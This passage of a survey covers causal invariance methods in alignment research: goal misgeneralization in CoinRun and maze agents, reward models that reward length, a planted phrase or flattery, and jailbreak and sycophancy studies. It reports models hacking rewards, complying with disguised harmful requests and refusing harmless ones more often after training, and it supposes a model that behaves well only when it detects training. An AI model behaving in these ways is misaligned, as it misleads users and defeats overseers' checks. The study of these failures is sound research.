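Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more randomization helped further. This is surprising because an agent that ignored the coin would have lost little reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent still hit a randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, mostly by accident. At that rate, it would collect about 99 percent of the coins in the mixed training set. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the agent also learned to find coins anywhere when they were spread over the last fifth of each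 training level.

Other tasks needed more variety. An agent searching for cheese in a maze kept heading for the corner where the cheese had usually been until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They found that it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The agent could not have learned from its training whether color or shape mattered, and someone would have had to think of this ambiguity before adding an environment to resolve it.

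### Reward models

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which scores its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores r such that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model will learn to be wordy.

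Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added a penalty to the training of the reward model. They sort answers into groups by a suspected cue, such as length, and minimize

preference error + λ × (differences in the distribution of scores between groups).

To test it, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the better answer in 80 percent of pairs and to the worse answer in the rest. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93 percent of the questions. That share was 63 percent with the penalty, and 20 percent when they applied it separately to the preferred and the rejected answers.

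The separate version probably did better because the simple one penalizes even a perfect reward model. 80 percent of the answers with the phrase are the better ones, so they should score higher on average. Comparing good answers only with good ones avoids this penalty, just as matching image features separately for each label avoids a similar problem under label shift.

In a test on film reviews that mentioned certain topics, the separate version reduced the influence of the topic but lowered accuracy from 74 to 58 percent on average, while the simple version raised accuracy to 88 percent.

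*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to work without naming the cues beforehand. It splits the reward model's features into two parts and computes the score from only one, the "causal" part. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the features are trained to prevent this. On unfamiliar dialogue data, CausalRM picked the preferred answer 62.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for a standard reward model. When the researchers added a misleading opening phrase to the training data, CausalRM's accuracy on familiar types of dialogue fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model.

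It is not clear why CausalRM works this well. Its "causal" part is trained to keep whatever predicts preferences, and the planted phrase predicts them. Without several environments, nothing in the data marks the phrase as spurious. A limit on how much information the "causal" part can hold may have helped.

Flattery is a harder problem because it may cause people to prefer an answer. It would then influence their choices in every environment, and an invariance method that worked perfectly would keep it as a cause of the label. Developers want to remove it because they care about the quality of the answer, not everything that sways the person judging it, but a method cannot learn that distinction from preference data alone.

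### Penalties and consistency across prompts

The most direct use of an invariance method is in language-model safety. A model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when the user hides it in a story. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treated different wordings of the same request as environments. They started from V-REx, the version of risk extrapolation that penalizes unequal errors across environments, and found that it can reward a model for getting worse.

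Suppose a model's error is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended ones. The average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so with a penalty weight of 10 on the variance, the total is 0.7. If the model gets worse at multiple-choice questions and its error on them rises to 0.3, the average rises to 0.4 but the variance falls to 0.01, so the total improves to 0.5.

Their solution uses prompts with easily checked answers as a fixed standard and applies the penalty only to the open-ended prompts. They report a 12.71 percent gain in accuracy across groups of related prompts and a 33.49 percent gain in consistency on unfamiliar ones.

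*Consistency training* pursues the same goal more simply. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues recorded a model's answer to a plain prompt, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained a misleading cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. They also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its answers.

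Training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the success rate of one set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. The model resisted users' wrong suggestions 89.2 percent of the time, up from 86.0. But it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, falling from 98.1 to 73.1 percent in one test. Matching activations worked about as well against wrong suggestions but was much weaker against jailbreaks.

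Like data augmentation, consistency training relies on people to decide which changes should not matter. It also depends on the model already responding well to the plain prompt, and can make the model consistently unsafe if it doesn't.

### How much did alignment research take?

Alignment research has made little direct use of causal invariance. The 2026 work on safety prompts adapted V-REx, and the 2020 work on agents built on ICP and IRM. CausalRM cites Bühlmann for the principle that a score should not depend on non-causal features, but its method does not compare environments. Irpan and colleagues trace consistency training to earlier work on data augmentation and cite neither IRM nor risk extrapolation. None of these methods uses transportability theory.

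David Krueger, who led the paper on risk extrapolation, also co-wrote the CoinRun study, which suggests in one sentence that invariant predictors might help but does not test them. He joined the study after its first version was public, so his work on both papers shows that people in both fields knew of the connection, but not that alignment research adopted a method from work on invariance.

Researchers at large companies have contributed to this work. Meta employees worked on *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Alibaba supported CausalRM, and Irpan's group tested a frontier model. But these papers report experiments, and none describes using an invariance penalty to train a released model.

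### Reasons for doubt and for further work

An invariance penalty computed from training errors cannot distinguish a model that always pursues the intended goal from one that behaves well when it detects training and pursues another goal otherwise. The two models behave identically in every training environment, so they make the same errors and receive the same penalty. Adding environments does not help if the second model detects that those are training too. Rosenfeld's counterexample to IRM has the same structure, since its rule uses only stable features near the training data and other features elsewhere.

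This limit applies to any method that judges a model only by its behavior in training, so it is not a reason to prefer ordinary training. Langosco and colleagues warn that capable systems with the wrong goal might deceive their operators, but their CoinRun agent failed because its training never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, not because it was deceptive. More varied training clearly helps with such failures.

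Language models also make it easier to get the environment labels that image collections usually lack, because a developer can rewrite a prompt in many ways and label each version. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, recommend targeted interventions when collecting preferences, instead of relying on comparisons people happen to have made. For example, researchers could show people the same answer with and without a flattering opening to measure how much flattery sways them. Developers could then decide whether the reward model should ignore flattery.
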